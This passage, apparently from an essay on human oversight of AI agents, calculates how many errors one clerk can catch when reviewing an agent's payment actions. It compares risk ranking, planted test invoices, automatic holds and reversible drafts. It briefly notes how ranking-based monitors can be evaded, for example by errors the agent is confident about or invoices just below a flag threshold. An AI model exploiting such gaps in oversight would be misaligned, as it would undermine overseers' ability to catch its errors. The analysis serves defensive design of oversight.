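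Green's objection also holds where machines act too fast or in numbers too large for people to follow. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need guardrails built in before deployment. A better screen would not have enabled one person to follow the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July 2026. It also cannot help an overseer whose manager makes her responsible without giving her the authority or time to act.

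In such cases, an organisation that still names a human overseer offers false reassurance. It could instead restrict what the system can do or choose a simpler system. Relins and Birks recommend using a purpose-built tool wherever one is viable, and pausing operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers can evaluate it for specific tasks.

### How much one reviewer can check

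Time is the easiest of these needs to calculate. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and the clerk needs 20 seconds to review one. At the laboratory reading speeds, 20 seconds is enough for 560 to 900 characters. She can review 180 actions an hour, or 30% of them. If she chooses them at random and detects 80% of the errors in them, she catches this share of all errors:

0.30 × 0.80 = 24%

Software could instead rank the actions by risk and send her the riskiest 30%. If these contain 90% of the errors, she catches three times as many in the same time:

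0.90 × 0.80 = 72%

If 1% of the agent's actions are wrong, it makes six errors an hour. The table shows how many of these get through under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Actions reviewed | Share of errors among them | Errors caught | Errors missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk, random choice | 30% | 30% | 24% | 4.6 |
| One clerk, random choice, with the screeners' breaks | 20% | 20% | 16% | 5.0 |
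| One clerk, ranked by risk | 30% | 90% | 72% | 1.7 |
| One clerk, ranked by risk, detecting 50% instead of 80% | 30% | 90% | 45% | 3.3 |
| Four clerks reviewing everything | 100% | 100% | 80% | 1.2 |

The clerk can review 180 actions an hour only if she works without a pause. With the screeners' limit of 20 minutes in every 30, she would review only 120, and the department would need five clerks instead of four to review everything. Risky actions are also likely to take longer to check than others, because she may have to phone a supplier to verify a new bank account. If the average review took 40 seconds, she would get through half as many.

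The 80% has to come from a test on this agent's own errors, with 20 seconds per review. Ranking could raise her detection rate, because about one in 33 of the actions she sees would be wrong instead of one in 100, and people tend to miss very rare signals. But the riskiest cases may also contain the errors that are hardest to recognise. The calculation also assumes that she never spoils a correct action.

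The 90% figure is probably the weakest assumption. If the ranking relies on the agent's own confidence, errors the agent makes confidently will go unreviewed. Fraudsters who learn that the software flags payments of 10,000 euros or more can send an invoice for 9,900. If the riskiest 30% contained only 30% of the errors, the ranking would be no better than a random choice.

The manager can test the ranking by having the clerk spend a tenth of her reviews on randomly chosen low-risk actions. That is 18 an hour, or 144 in an eight-hour day. If the ranking works as assumed, only about one in 700 of these actions is wrong, so she will find an error roughly once every six working days. Confirming the 90% figure would take months, but a sudden run of errors would reveal much sooner that the ranking had failed.

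The clerk leaves 420 actions an hour unreviewed. If each action has to wait for approval, the queue after eight hours will contain nearly 19 hours of review work. If the agent may go ahead without approval, she reviews only 30% of its actions. When a company says that a human reviews its agent's payments, an auditor should ask what share of them that person reviews.

### Measures for the five properties

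Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to support overseers but give no cost figures. They recommend combining several, partly because some, such as breaks, rotation and planted errors, still work when the overseer's judgement has weakened.

Airports already plant errors: their X-ray machines insert images of fictitious weapons into pictures of real bags. An accounts manager could do the same with false invoices. If the clerk caught 40 out of 50, her true detection rate could be from about 67% to 89%. A test of this size would reveal a large drop in attention but could easily miss a small one. The planted invoices would also make errors more common than usual, so she might do better than in a normal week. If she approved a planted invoice, the software would have to stop the payment before it reached the bank.

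Automatic holds can give the clerk much more time for the cases that need it. Suppose conventional software holds every first payment to a new bank account, which is 2% of the 600 actions. If she works only on these 12 cases an hour, she has five minutes for each instead of 20 seconds. The software can also check the arithmetic on all 600 actions and look for duplicates. No human reviews the other 588 actions, so the department has to be confident that the hold rules cover the most expensive errors.

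Some oversight measures take up time the clerk needs for others. If she has to form her own view of each payment before she sees the agent's proposal, she is more likely to notice an error, but she may need 40 seconds per payment instead of 20. So it makes sense to require this step only for large or irreversible payments.

| Property | Design measure | Failure it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
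| Memory | External records: one current file of bank details that states who confirmed each change and how | The agent takes an old account number from a long email thread, or the clerk misremembers who phoned whom | Someone has to maintain the file, and one wrong entry can affect every later payment |
| Self-repair | Reversible actions: payments remain drafts until the evening | The agent or the clerk notices an error only after approval | Suppliers wait longer, and urgent payments need an exception |
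| Fatigue | Rotation between reviewing and other work, with inserted test cases | The clerk detects fewer errors as time passes, or approves without reading | More trained staff, and reviewing time spent on false invoices |
| Decision speed | Automatic holds on new accounts, unusual amounts and sudden bursts of payments | Money leaves before the clerk can investigate | Late payments, lost discounts and a queue of held cases |
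| Exactness | Exact checks by conventional software of totals, duplicates and account numbers | The agent produces a precise amount or account number that is wrong | Programming and upkeep, false alarms when formats change, and no protection against errors that nobody foresaw |
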